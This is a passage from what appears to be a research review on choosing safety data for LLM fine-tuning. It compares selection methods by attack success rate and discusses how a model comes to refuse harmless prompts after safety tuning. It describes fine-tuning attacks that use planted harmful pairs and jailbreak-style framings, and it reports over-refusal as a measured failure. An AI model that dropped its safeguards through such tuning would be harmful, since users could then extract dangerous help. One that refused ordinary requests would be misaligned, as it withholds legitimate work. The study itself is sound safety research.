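In one candidate example, the user asks how to deface Mount Rushmore. The dataset's refusal scores 0.14, and the model's own answer, which contains some harmful suggestions, scores −0.10. The difference is 0.24, so DataRx ranks the example highly. In another, the user asks how to rob the Louvre. The dataset's refusal scores 0.15, but the model's own refusal scores 0.17, so the difference is −0.02 and the example ranks near the bottom.

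In the main experiments, the researchers tuned three aligned models on seven tasks: two kinds of mathematics problem, sentence completion, commonsense reasoning, medical questions, code and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 in total. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful prompts.

| Model and safety dataset | No safety data | Random | Longest answers | Stratified refusals | Centroid refusals | DataRx |
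|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BeaverTails | 20.2% | 59.2% | 50.2% | 27.9% | 31.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Aegis | 20.2% | 7.5% | 53.7% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, BeaverTails | 19.1% | 50.1% | 56.7% | 22.7% | 27.7% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Aegis | 19.1% | 13.8% | 57.3% | 5.7% | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, BeaverTails | 78.8% | 88.3% | 86.4% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 62.4% |
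| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Aegis | 78.8% | 37.8% | 83.1% | 32.9% | 32.7% | 30.0% |

DataRx gave the lowest average in every row. It beat stratified refusals by 9 to 14 points with BeaverTails but by only 1 to 3 points with Aegis, and the researchers report no repeated runs. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 17.2% instead of 13.7% for Llama with BeaverTails, and 5.5% instead of 4.3% with Aegis. DataRx is ahead with either set of figures.

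The averages combine very different results across tasks. After Llama was tuned on GSM8K, adding the Aegis examples that DataRx selected cut the attack success rate from 31.0% to 0.9%. For programming data, the same method cut it only from 28.5% to 15.0%, and for translation from 14.0% to 10.6%. The amount of safety data doesn't explain this, since the programming run had more safety examples than the GSM8K run.

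For Llama and Qwen, adding safety data changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points on any task. Mistral was less stable and lost 3.2 points on GSM8K when trained with the examples DataRx chose from BeaverTails. For both Llama and Qwen, DataRx's accuracy figures with BeaverTails and Aegis are identical to two decimal places on six of the seven tasks, which suggests a copying error.

To test whether targeting missing refusals helps, the researchers compared the full score, which uses both the dataset's answer and the model's own, with a version that uses only the dataset's answer. On Llama, the full score lowered the average attack success rate from 3.4% to 0.7% with Aegis and from 6.7% to 3.2% with BeaverTails. The rate also fell by 0.9 to 5.1 points on Qwen and Mistral. Looking for missing refusals therefore seems to help beyond choosing clear ones. However, it requires the model to answer every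 prompt in the safety dataset, and random sampling does not.

### Unsafe answers in safety datasets

In the DataRx experiments, random "safety" examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's attack success rate, probably because many of the dataset's answers are unsafe. Its creators included both safe and unsafe answers to teach models the difference. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that annotators labelled 55% of the 333,963 question-answer pairs unsafe. The answers came from the Alpaca model, according to *Representation Noising* (2024), whose researchers had to generate their own refusals for the unsafe questions.

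*DataRx* says that its random baseline samples from the safety dataset and mentions no filter, but it restricts the stratified, centroid and DataRx selections to refusals. If the random baseline sampled from the whole dataset, about 40 of the 72 examples added to GSM8K would have been unsafe. That could plausibly do serious damage, since Qi and colleagues needed only 100 explicitly harmful pairs to make Llama-2-Chat comply fully with 80% of harmful prompts.

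Two other baselines support this explanation. In one, Llama 2 13B rewrote the randomly chosen safety data in the style of the task. In the other, the model being tuned rewrote the answers. Both changed the answers, and on Llama 3 with BeaverTails, most of the damage disappeared. The attack success rates were 20.5% and 21.5%, about the same as with no safety data. Mistral already complied with many harmful requests, and when it rewrote the answers, the rate stayed at 82.2%.

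Even if the random baseline used only pairs labelled safe, the answers could still be the problem, because a safe answer isn't necessarily a refusal and annotators agreed on these labels only 82% of the time. To test this more directly, Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write refusals for about 3,000 harmful BeaverTails prompts, at a cost of about $0.70, and compared them with random pairs labelled safe. The refusals led to a lower attack success rate at every sample size. The prompts and the model that wrote the answers also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate refusal as the cause.

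The gap between random sampling and stratified refusals on BeaverTails (59.2% against 27.9% for Llama) is therefore poor evidence that stratifying helps. It probably reflects the refusal filter, which only the stratified method used. Comparing against a random sample of filtered refusals would show whether stratifying itself helps, but *DataRx* doesn't include that comparison.

The filter may also have let some bad examples through. Adding stratified BeaverTails refusals made Llama less safe, raising its rate from 20.2% to 27.9%, which real refusals shouldn't do. One of the candidates that DataRx ranked lowest contains a question about how to slip an insect into someone's food. The dataset's answer mentions a friend who enjoys eating bugs and starts to suggest how to do it. DataRx gives such an answer a low score even if a classifier has mislabeled it as a refusal. This extra screening may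 explain part of DataRx's large lead on BeaverTails.

The failure of longest-answer selection fits the same pattern. Choosing the longest answers works quite well for task data, but with safety data it raised the attack success rate for all three models and both datasets. With Aegis, Llama's rate rose to 53.7%, while random examples from the same dataset lowered it to 7.5%. The researchers suggest that refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens, so longer answers don't provide a stronger safety signal. That could explain why long answers don't help, but not why they do so much harm. A simpler explanation is that refusals are usually short, so the longest answers in a safety dataset tend to be ones that comply.

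### Relevance and diversity together

Choosing safety examples by their similarity to the tuning data may select many near-copies of the same refusal. In *SPARD* (ICML 2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues therefore reward safety examples both for resembling the tuning data and for differing from each other. They designed the method to defend against an attacker, so 10% of their tuning data consists of planted harmful pairs.

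Each safety example *i* gets a relevance *qᵢ*, its highest cosine similarity to any example in the tuning data. SPARD then looks for a subset *C* with a high value of

$$\det(\hat{K}_C) = \Big(\prod_{i \in C} q_i^{2\beta}\Big) \det(K_C)$$

where *K_C* is the table of similarities between the chosen examples. The determinant, a single number computed from this table, shrinks towards zero when the examples are alike. The exponent β, which the researchers set to 4, controls the weight of relevance.

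For two examples with similarity *c*, the determinant is 1 − *c*². Suppose A, B and C have relevance 0.95, 0.94 and 0.85. A and B are near-copies with a similarity of 0.98, while A and C have a similarity of 0.5. A and B together have a value of 0.95⁸ × 0.94⁸ × 0.04, or about 0.016. A and C have a value of 0.95⁸ × 0.85⁸ × 0.75, or about 0.14, so SPARD selects A and C even though C is less relevant than B. For larger subsets, SPARD adds one example at a time, choosing whichever raises the value most.

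SPARD also changes the training. After each step on the tuning data, it checks the loss on a safety example. If the loss ℓ is above a threshold τ, it moves the weights back along the safety gradient *g* by a step of size

$$\alpha = \min\left(\frac{\ell - \tau}{\|g\|^2}, \; \eta\right)$$

The first term is the step size that would bring the loss down to the threshold if the loss changed linearly, and η caps it. With a loss of 0.5, a threshold of 0.2 and a squared gradient length of 10,000, the step size would be (0.5 − 0.2)/10,000 = 0.00003. The researchers call this correction a projection.

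They tested different choices of safety examples, both with this correction and with ordinary mixing. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tuned on GSM8K, averaged over four sources of planted harmful data. Safety examples made up 3% of the tuning data.

| Choice of safety examples | ASR, ordinary mixing | ASR, with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.6% | 15.9% |
| Least similar to the tuning data | 82.1% | 58.8% |
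| Most similar to the tuning data | 74.6% | 16.5% |
| Relevance and diversity | 74.9% | 9.5% |

The rate was 19.0% before tuning and 87.9% after tuning without safety data. The full SPARD method made the model safer than it was before tuning, and accuracy on GSM8K was 85.8%, compared with 86.8% for tuning without any defence. But under ordinary mixing, SPARD's choice of examples did no better than random selection, so a developer who adopts its selection rule and trains as usual shouldn't expect the full method's results.

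The choice of examples mattered more with the projection. Selecting only for relevance did slightly worse than random selection, and adding diversity cut the rate by 7 points. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues raised the average similarity of the safety examples to the tuning data in steps. The attack success rate fell from 68.8% to 11.4%, then rose to 16.6% when the examples were very similar. They attribute the rise to near-copies that cover too few kinds of harm.

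### Learning which safety examples resist an attack

*Pharmacist* (2025) selects safety data for an earlier stage, when a developer is aligning a base model that other people will later tune. Like SEAL, it learns a weight for each example, but it weights the safety examples and simulates a later attack:

$$\min_w \; f\big(\theta^*(w) - \alpha \nabla h(\theta^*(w))\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \gamma_i(w) \, g_i(\theta)$$

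The inner problem trains a model on the safety examples, each with loss *gᵢ* and weight γ*ᵢ*. Pharmacist then takes one small step of size α to reduce the loss *h* on unsafe answers, which makes those answers more likely. Finally, it measures the loss *f* on safe answers to the same harmful prompts. An example gains weight if training on it helps the model keep giving safe answers after the harmful step. To save compute, Pharmacist replaces the full inner training run with a single step.

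In the main experiment, the researchers used Pharmacist to choose 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails examples. They aligned base Llama 2 7B on this subset, then tuned it on 1,000 examples that were either all GSM8K problems or included 5% to 30% harmful pairs. They repeated the experiment with a second dataset, RepNoise-Refusal, choosing 2,500 of its 5,018 examples. A moderation model judged the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

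| Unsafe answers after tuning | All safety examples | Random | Least similar to the task | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, harmless GSM8K | 57.5% | 59.7% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| BeaverTails, average over all mixtures | 62.1% | 65.1% | 76.7% | 61.6% |
| RepNoise-Refusal, harmless GSM8K | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| RepNoise-Refusal, average over all mixtures | 25.9% | 29.5% | 29.3% | 25.9% |

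Pharmacist beat random selection by about 4 points on average with both datasets. The choice of dataset mattered far more. After tuning on harmless GSM8K problems, a model aligned on 2,500 random RepNoise-Refusal examples gave unsafe answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 57.5% for one aligned on all 11,604 BeaverTails examples. This BeaverTails pool probably contains only pairs labelled safe in the dataset's smaller release, because its size is almost exactly nine-tenths of the number of such pairs. A base model may thus learn very little about refusing from thousands of answers that annotators considered safe.

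Pharmacist's advantage over random selection also depends on its settings. With 10% harmful data in the tuning mixture, 61.3% of answers were unsafe under the default settings, compared with 65.1% under random selection. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 removed the advantage (65.9% unsafe), as did training the selector with batches of two, five or eight examples instead of ten (65.8% to 66.2%).

On the newer base models Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, Pharmacist again beat random selection, by 2.7 and 4.0 points, but aligning on the full dataset produced even safer models. Selecting the examples took 3.9 hours, longer than the 3.0 hours it took to train Llama 2 on all the safety examples. Pharmacist therefore saves time only if a developer reuses the selected subset for several models.

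### Whether safety examples should resemble the task

Hsiung and colleagues found that safety examples unlike the later task preserved more refusals. SPARD's results favour examples similar to that task. In the Pharmacist experiments with BeaverTails, Hsiung and colleagues' rule did much worse than random selection.

SPARD's result contradicts theirs less than it seems to. SPARD measures how similar safety examples are to tuning data that include planted harmful pairs, and a refusal of a harmful request will usually resemble those pairs more than it resembles a mathematics problem. In a plot of the embeddings, the most "relevant" safety examples cluster around the attack data. The rule therefore largely matches refusals to the attack. A developer with harmless task data has no harmful pairs to match, so the same rule could choose quite different examples.

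The disagreement with *Pharmacist* is harder to explain, because both studies chose safety data before the later tuning. A difference in the quality of the safety answers may explain it. Hsiung and colleagues' answers came from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refuses reliably. The answers in BeaverTails are much more varied, and choosing the examples least like mathematics problems may have favoured examples that teach refusal poorly. With RepNoise-Refusal, the least similar examples did about as well as random ones on average, though slightly worse when the later data were harmless. This suggests checking that the answers are refusals before using similarity to choose among them.

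## The amount of safety data and the refusal of harmless requests

The first few hundred safety examples bring most of the reduction in a model's harmful answers. Adding more reduces harmful answers only slightly further, and the model refuses more and more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Scores on skill benchmarks barely change as these refusals increase. Developers can avoid some of them by adding harmless prompts that look dangerous, or by rewriting the safe answers so that they don't all open with the same refusal.

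### From 100 to 2,000 safety examples

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 random pairs from a cleaned version of Alpaca, then tuned base LLaMA 7B on each mixture with LoRA. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals.

The researchers read the first 50 answers that the model tuned without safety data gave to a set of malicious instructions, and judged 44 of them unsafe. For larger comparisons, they trained a reward model to score the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 4. Scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B showed a similar pattern.

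The reward model was trained only on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and it rated helpful answers to ordinary requests as harmful. A model could therefore have scored better by answering less. But the researchers saw the same pattern after retraining the reward model with 2,000 helpful examples, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave similar results, so most of the improvement is probably real.

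Capability hardly changed:

| Safety examples added | Share of training data | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.9 | 34.2 | 79.7 | 31.2 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 77.2 | 34.6 | 79.7 | 31.8 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.1 | 34.8 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.2 | 35.2 | 79.3 | 30.8 |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 77.3 | 34.6 | 79.8 | 33.5 |
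| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.1 | 34.6 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

BoolQ tests reading, OpenBookQA tests science knowledge, and PIQA tests physical common sense. The AlpacaEval figures come from only 300 prompts, which gives each a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the apparent gains may well be due to chance.

Refusals of harmless prompts changed with the amount of safety data. Bianchi and colleagues report that the model with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. They suspect that the safety data contained too few examples like those in XSTest. If nearly every training prompt that contains "kill" comes with a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing whenever it sees the word, and it will then refuse to explain how to kill weeds.

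Developers can't assume that the often-quoted figure of 3% applies to other datasets. Bianchi and colleagues kept the task data at 20,000 pairs throughout, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the share of safety examples from the effect of their number. A developer with 200,000 task pairs can't tell from it whether to add 600 safety examples (the same number) or 6,000 (the same share).

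The wording of the safety prompts also affected how often models refused malicious instructions. Bianchi and colleagues had rewritten questions such as "How do I break into a house?" as instructions, in this case to write a step-by-step guide. Models trained on the original questions complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten versions. One possible reason is that Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, so a model that sees refusals only after questions could learn to refuse questions and obey instructions. An even mix of questions and instructions worked about as well as instructions alone.

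Safety tests also need careful wording, because the form of a prompt can change the result. Even the model trained without safety data gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it complied when told to write an argument for the same claim.

### Diminishing returns

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* later found the same diminishing returns. The first 250 random safety examples lowered the average harmfulness score by 1.42 on the same 0-to-4 scale, while going from 500 examples to 1,000 lowered it by only 0.07. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose noticeably as the number of safety examples grew, both with random sampling and with the paper's refusal-based selection rules. A good selection rule may let a developer use fewer safety examples, but it doesn't prevent large numbers of them from causing these refusals.

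This curve applies when the safety data teach refusal. *DataRx* mixed varying shares of safety data into GSM8K. A small number of Aegis examples sharply lowered the attack success rate. Adding more data from BeaverTails, which contains many unsafe answers, made the models less safe, but choosing the examples by DataRx's score reduced this effect.

Even with Aegis, adding more examples sometimes raised the attack success rate again. The researchers suggest that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk and that the model overfitted to them. Safer models again tended to refuse more of XSTest's safe prompts.

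### Forty thousand refusals on one topic

An experiment on political persuasion produced severe over-refusal. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that would refuse to write propaganda or targeted political persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same election. They tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 40,401 harmful political prompts paired with refusals, without any harmless examples.

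The model wrote these refusals itself when given an added instruction to refuse, and a moderation model checked them. The first attempt failed to produce an acceptable refusal for about 20% of the prompts. The researchers retried those prompts with stronger instructions, because dropping them might have removed the hardest cases. The table shows the results after four passes through the data.

| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
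|---|---|---|
| Harmful political prompts refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe answers, average of three general safety tests | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| XSTest safe prompts refused | 2.0% | 74.0% |

Although every training prompt was about politics, unsafe answers on other subjects almost disappeared. The last row suggests that the model had started to refuse almost anything that sounded risky, which would be a simpler explanation than a transfer of safety from politics to other topics. López-Ávila and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects.

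A large safety gain doesn't have to come with this many refusals of harmless requests. The researchers based their recipe on an earlier method called ThinkSafe, which uses harmful prompts on many subjects. In ThinkSafe's published results, the same model gave an average of 5.6% unsafe answers on the same three tests and refused only 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. The comparison is rough because the test prompts and generation settings may differ. It also doesn't show whether reducing unsafe answers further, from 5.6% to 0.1%, causes a disproportionate rise in refusals of safe prompts.

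López-Ávila and colleagues then added harmless examples in several ways. They trained the model to keep its original word probabilities on these examples, so the results reflect a change in the loss as well as in the data.

One comparison used about 5,000 harmless prompts, with answers either from an outside dataset or from Qwen itself. The tuned model refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained on the outside answers. When trained on its own answers, it refused 5.2% but gave modestly more unsafe answers. The researchers had checked only Qwen's answers for refusals, which may explain part of the difference.

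Another method uses a generator to turn harmful political prompts into harmless ones on the same topic. The researchers added 4,986 of these harmless prompts to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 separate pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. This is a good tradeoff, but the test prompts came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts, and real users may word their requests in ways the model handles less well.

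The researchers also tried nearly 12,000 harmless prompts of 18 types that sound dangerous, and these reduced refusals on XSTest too. Their effect on unsafe answers is unclear, because the paper reports a decrease in its main text and an increase in a figure caption.

### Hard prompts and harmless look-alikes

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* tests a similar remedy on two aligned Llama models, with better controls. The researchers took 5,000 adversarial prompts, sampled 64 answers to each from the model they were about to tune, and had three moderation models vote on every answer. The hardness of a prompt *p* is the share of harmful answers:

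$$\text{hardness}(p) = \frac{\text{number of answers judged harmful}}{64}$$

A prompt that draws 16 harmful answers has a hardness of 0.25. The researchers kept only prompts with a hardness above 0 and below 1. A prompt that never draws a harmful answer exposes no weakness, and one that always does leaves no safe answer to train on. This left 2,388 prompts for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2,488 for the 3-billion-parameter one. For each prompt, the researchers randomly chose one of the model's own safe answers as the training answer.

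They trained on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half. In two further runs, they alternated the harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless look-alikes, which use the role-play and hypothetical framings typical of jailbreaks but ask for something innocent. For the look-alikes, they trained on answers in which the model had complied. As a control, they trained on ordinary harmless prompts alone. Each harmful prompt had the same answer in every run that included it, so differences in the answers don't affect the comparison between hard and random prompts.

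| Training data | Harmful prompts answered | Look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 8B, ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B, random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| 8B, hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 8B, random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
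| 3B, none | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 3B, ordinary harmless prompts | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| 3B, random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| 3B, hardest half and look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| 3B, random half and look-alikes | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

About 1,200 harmful prompts were enough to make the 8B model refuse around a third of plain harmless requests, and the 3B model around half. The control hardly changed these refusals, so the harmful prompts must be responsible. Adding look-alikes removed much of the increase, but both models still refused far more plain requests than before.

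When the mixture included harmless look-alikes, training on the hardest half of the prompts led to fewer harmful answers than training on a random half, but the refusal rate on look-alikes was 14 to 19 points higher. Changing the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts might have a similar effect, but the researchers tried only equal numbers.

The 8B model did less well on a second set of adversarial prompts. It gave harmful answers to 3.2% of them before tuning, 2.9% after training on the hardest half with look-alikes, and 4.4% after training on the random half with look-alikes. On this test, the first mixture kept little of the safety gain, and the second left the model less safe than before tuning. The 3B model still improved, with harmful answers falling from 6.5% to 1.8% with the hardest half and 3.8% with the random half.

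### Safe answers without a stock refusal

The other remedy keeps the harmful prompts and changes the answers. Most of the answers in Bianchi and colleagues' safety data begin with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which of these two parts causes over-refusal. They tuned four base models on 1,024 Alpaca pairs and 256 of these safety examples, a much larger share than 3%.

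A language model rewrote the same 256 answers in several versions. One kept only the stock refusal, another kept the refusal and the reason, and a third kept only the reason. In another version, the reason named the requested act, for example "counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behavior is illegal". The table shows how many of XSTest's safe prompts the models answered, not counting partial refusals and evasive answers.

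| Safe prompts answered | Refusal only | Refusal and reason | Reason only | Reason that names the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 39% | 71% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 49% | 75% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 44% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 37% | 65% | 72% |

Dropping the stock refusal raised the share of answered prompts by 24 to 32 points compared with the usual format. The models still declined harmful requests, though in a different style. For example, the Llama model tuned on reasons gave instructions for blowing up a balloon, but when asked how to blow up a house, it replied that this is highly illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help for problems with the home. A keyword search for "I'm sorry" would wrongly count this reply as harmful.

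Safety declined only slightly. On a set of malicious instructions, the models trained only on reasons complied with 3% to 6%, compared with 0% to 3% for the usual format. With reasons that named the act, compliance was 5% to 8%. When GPT-5.1 judged the answers instead, compliance was at most 2% with either kind of reason. On four collections of jailbreak-style prompts, the Llama and Mistral models trained only on reasons were about as safe as those trained on the usual format.

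Kim and Kim cut the reasons to one sentence, nearly as short as the stock refusals. The models still answered many more safe prompts than those trained on refusals alone, so answer length doesn't explain the result.

A repeated opening seems to be a large part of the problem. Adding "Thank you for asking!" before every reason cut the share of safe prompts that Llama answered from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 different wordings raised the share from 39% to 55%. If every safety example opens the same way, a model may learn to produce that opening whenever a prompt contains a suspicious word, and the opening then shapes the rest of the answer.

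Kim and Kim looked for this link to single words by adding the stock refusal only to answers to prompts that contained a particular keyword. With "shoot" as the keyword, the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%. The evidence from other keywords was weaker. With "kill", the share fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three prompts out of 50. Compliance with harmless "money" prompts fell from 60% to 42% even when the stock refusals were added for other keywords.

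Refusals that give reasons kept their advantage over stock refusals with up to 2,048 safety examples. But all the models were base models before tuning. An aligned model may already open its refusals with a stock phrase, and tuning it on 256 examples that lack the phrase might not change that.

### Skill and willingness to answer

In these experiments, extra safety data mainly increased refusals and had little effect on capability. Bianchi and colleagues' benchmark scores stayed level, but their model gave wary responses to more than half of the safe XSTest prompts. Kim and Kim's changes to the safe answers also had little effect on capability. Averaged over six benchmarks, Llama scored 54.1 with the usual format and 53.3 with reasons only, while Mistral scored 47.1 and 47.7. Without the stock refusals, Llama lost 6 points on MMLU but Mistral gained 4, so these results are not evidence of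 a general effect.

Many capability benchmarks can't detect over-refusal. The usual software for BoolQ, OpenBookQA and PIQA compares the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed set of answers, so the model cannot refuse. AlpacaEval allows refusals, but most of its prompts are ordinary requests that don't resemble harmful ones. Unchanged scores on these tests show that the model has kept its knowledge, but it may still refuse harmless requests that call for that knowledge.

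Safety training can reduce general ability, however, as *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* showed when it trained all the weights. The studies of safety data in this section all used LoRA, which may have limited the loss, but none of them compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same mixtures.

How much the added refusals matter depends on what users ask. Suppose an assistant receives 100 adversarial, harmful requests and 9,900 plain, harmless ones. At the rates in *Self-Mined Hardness*, the original 8B model would give about 12 harmful answers and refuse about 450 harmless requests. After training on the hardest prompts alone, it would give 2 harmful answers and refuse about 3,170 harmless requests. With look-alikes added, it would give 5 harmful answers and refuse about 1,420 harmless requests. Real traffic would probably produce fewer refusals, since these harmless prompts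 come from a safety dataset, but training would still add many refusals of harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevented.

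## How training settings and measurement change the result

The learning rate, the number of passes, the random seed and the judge can each change the attack success rate by as much as many selection rules do. A gap of a few points between two rules may therefore have nothing to do with the examples selected. Yet in most comparisons of selection rules, researchers train one model per rule and attribute any difference in refusals to the data.

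### The learning rate

Before testing its selection rule, *DataRx* tuned three aligned models on seven tasks without safety data, using learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. The higher learning rate led to a larger rise in the attack success rate for all three models and on most tasks. It also gave better accuracy on most tasks, so choosing a learning rate by accuracy alone will tend to weaken refusals more. The starting model mattered too. Before tuning, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 65.5% of DirectHarm4's harmful requests, compared with 12.8% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5. Mistral became much less safe even at the lower learning rate.

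The researchers present this as a challenge to Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024). *Do as I do (Safely)* concluded that ordinary users are unlikely to make a model unsafe by accident when they tune it on tasks with clear right answers. Eiras and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on each of seven such datasets. The tuned models complied with none of AdvBench's harmful instructions and with 14% to 18% of a separate set of harmful questions, compared with 19% of that set before tuning.

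Both results can be right. Eiras and colleagues trained with LoRA at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which they copied from Qi and colleagues, who had updated all the weights. Developers often run LoRA at a higher rate, and at this one the model barely learned some of the tasks. On WinoGrande, where each question has two options, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 52.0%, which is close to chance, whereas Llama 3 reached 84.6% in the *DataRx* experiments. The WinoGrande run therefore can't establish how learning the task affects refusals.

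HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, is better evidence for their conclusion. Accuracy rose from 26.9% to 93.6%, and the model still refused every AdvBench instruction. Some task data therefore seem safe for a well-aligned model at a moderate learning rate, but this doesn't extend to higher rates or weaker models. The two papers used different models, prompts and judges, so only the comparison within *DataRx* isolates the learning rate.

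### Batch size and number of passes

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage that other researchers blame on harmless data. When they tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, adjusting the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches per update cut the attack success rate from 16.0% to 4.6%, while MT-Bench scores stayed similar. The 4.6% figure is probably slightly too low, because they compared many settings on the same harmful prompts and judged the answers by keywords.

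The effect of extra passes over the training data depended on the learning rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the attack success rate stayed high however long training ran. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, more passes lowered it from 15.6% to 8.6%, and the model's conversation score stayed the same or improved.

A simple model of training suggests why small steps and large batches help. Suppose each update moves the weights by η in a useful direction and adds a random error of about ησ/√*B*, where *B* is the batch size and σ measures how much the examples' gradients differ. After *n* updates, the useful progress is *T* = *n*η and the random errors have added up to a drift of about

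$$\sqrt{n} \cdot \frac{\eta\sigma}{\sqrt{B}} = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{T\eta}{B}}$$

A learning rate ten times lower needs ten times as many updates for the same progress, but it cuts the random drift in the weights by a factor of about 3.2. Quadrupling the batch size halves the drift. If refusals survive only while the weights stay near those of the aligned model, less drift should preserve more of them. These estimates are only approximate for Adam, and they ignore any damage from moving the weights in the useful direction.

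The choice of data still made a large difference in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Tuning on 15,000 Orca examples gave an attack success rate of 0%, compared with 16.0% for a similar number of Dolly examples. Orca was slightly more similar than Dolly to a publicly available safety dataset. Hsiung and colleagues' account would predict a higher attack success rate for the more similar dataset, but all the similarities were close to zero.

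*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the harm from fine-tuning on selected harmless examples depended on the learning rate, the batch size and the size of the subset. A ranking of selection rules at one learning rate may therefore not hold at another.

Changing the training method can also preserve refusals. Alssum and colleagues preserved more refusals on the same task data by replaying safety examples and training the model to match its outputs from before tuning. Kim and colleagues kept a moving average of the weights during training, which lowered the attack success rate to about 2.7% without any safety data.

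### Harmful answers and task accuracy together

Developers normally choose training settings by how well the model does the task. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that safety researchers should do the same. They tuned four instruct models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) using Alpaca and four datasets with checkable answers: GSM8K, a set of science questions with worked reasoning, ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage).

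They also varied the LoRA settings. LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

The rank *r* is the width of the thin matrices. For a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 16 means training about 131,000 numbers and rank 64 about 524,000, instead of all 16.8 million in *W*. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried both ranks and adapted either all the linear layers or only two of the matrices in each attention layer. With five passes per run, this gave 400 saved models.

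The factor α/*r*, which scales the change, was 1 in this study and 2 in *DataRx*, so the two studies trained differently even though both used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Vishnubhotla and colleagues took that rate from the documentation of Unsloth, a tuning library, and never varied it, which is a weakness because their paper argues for choosing settings by accuracy.

The researchers sent each model 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources and used Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, to classify the answers. The table shows the share classified as harmful before tuning and for the most accurate saved model on each task.

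| Model | Before tuning | GSM8K | Science questions | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

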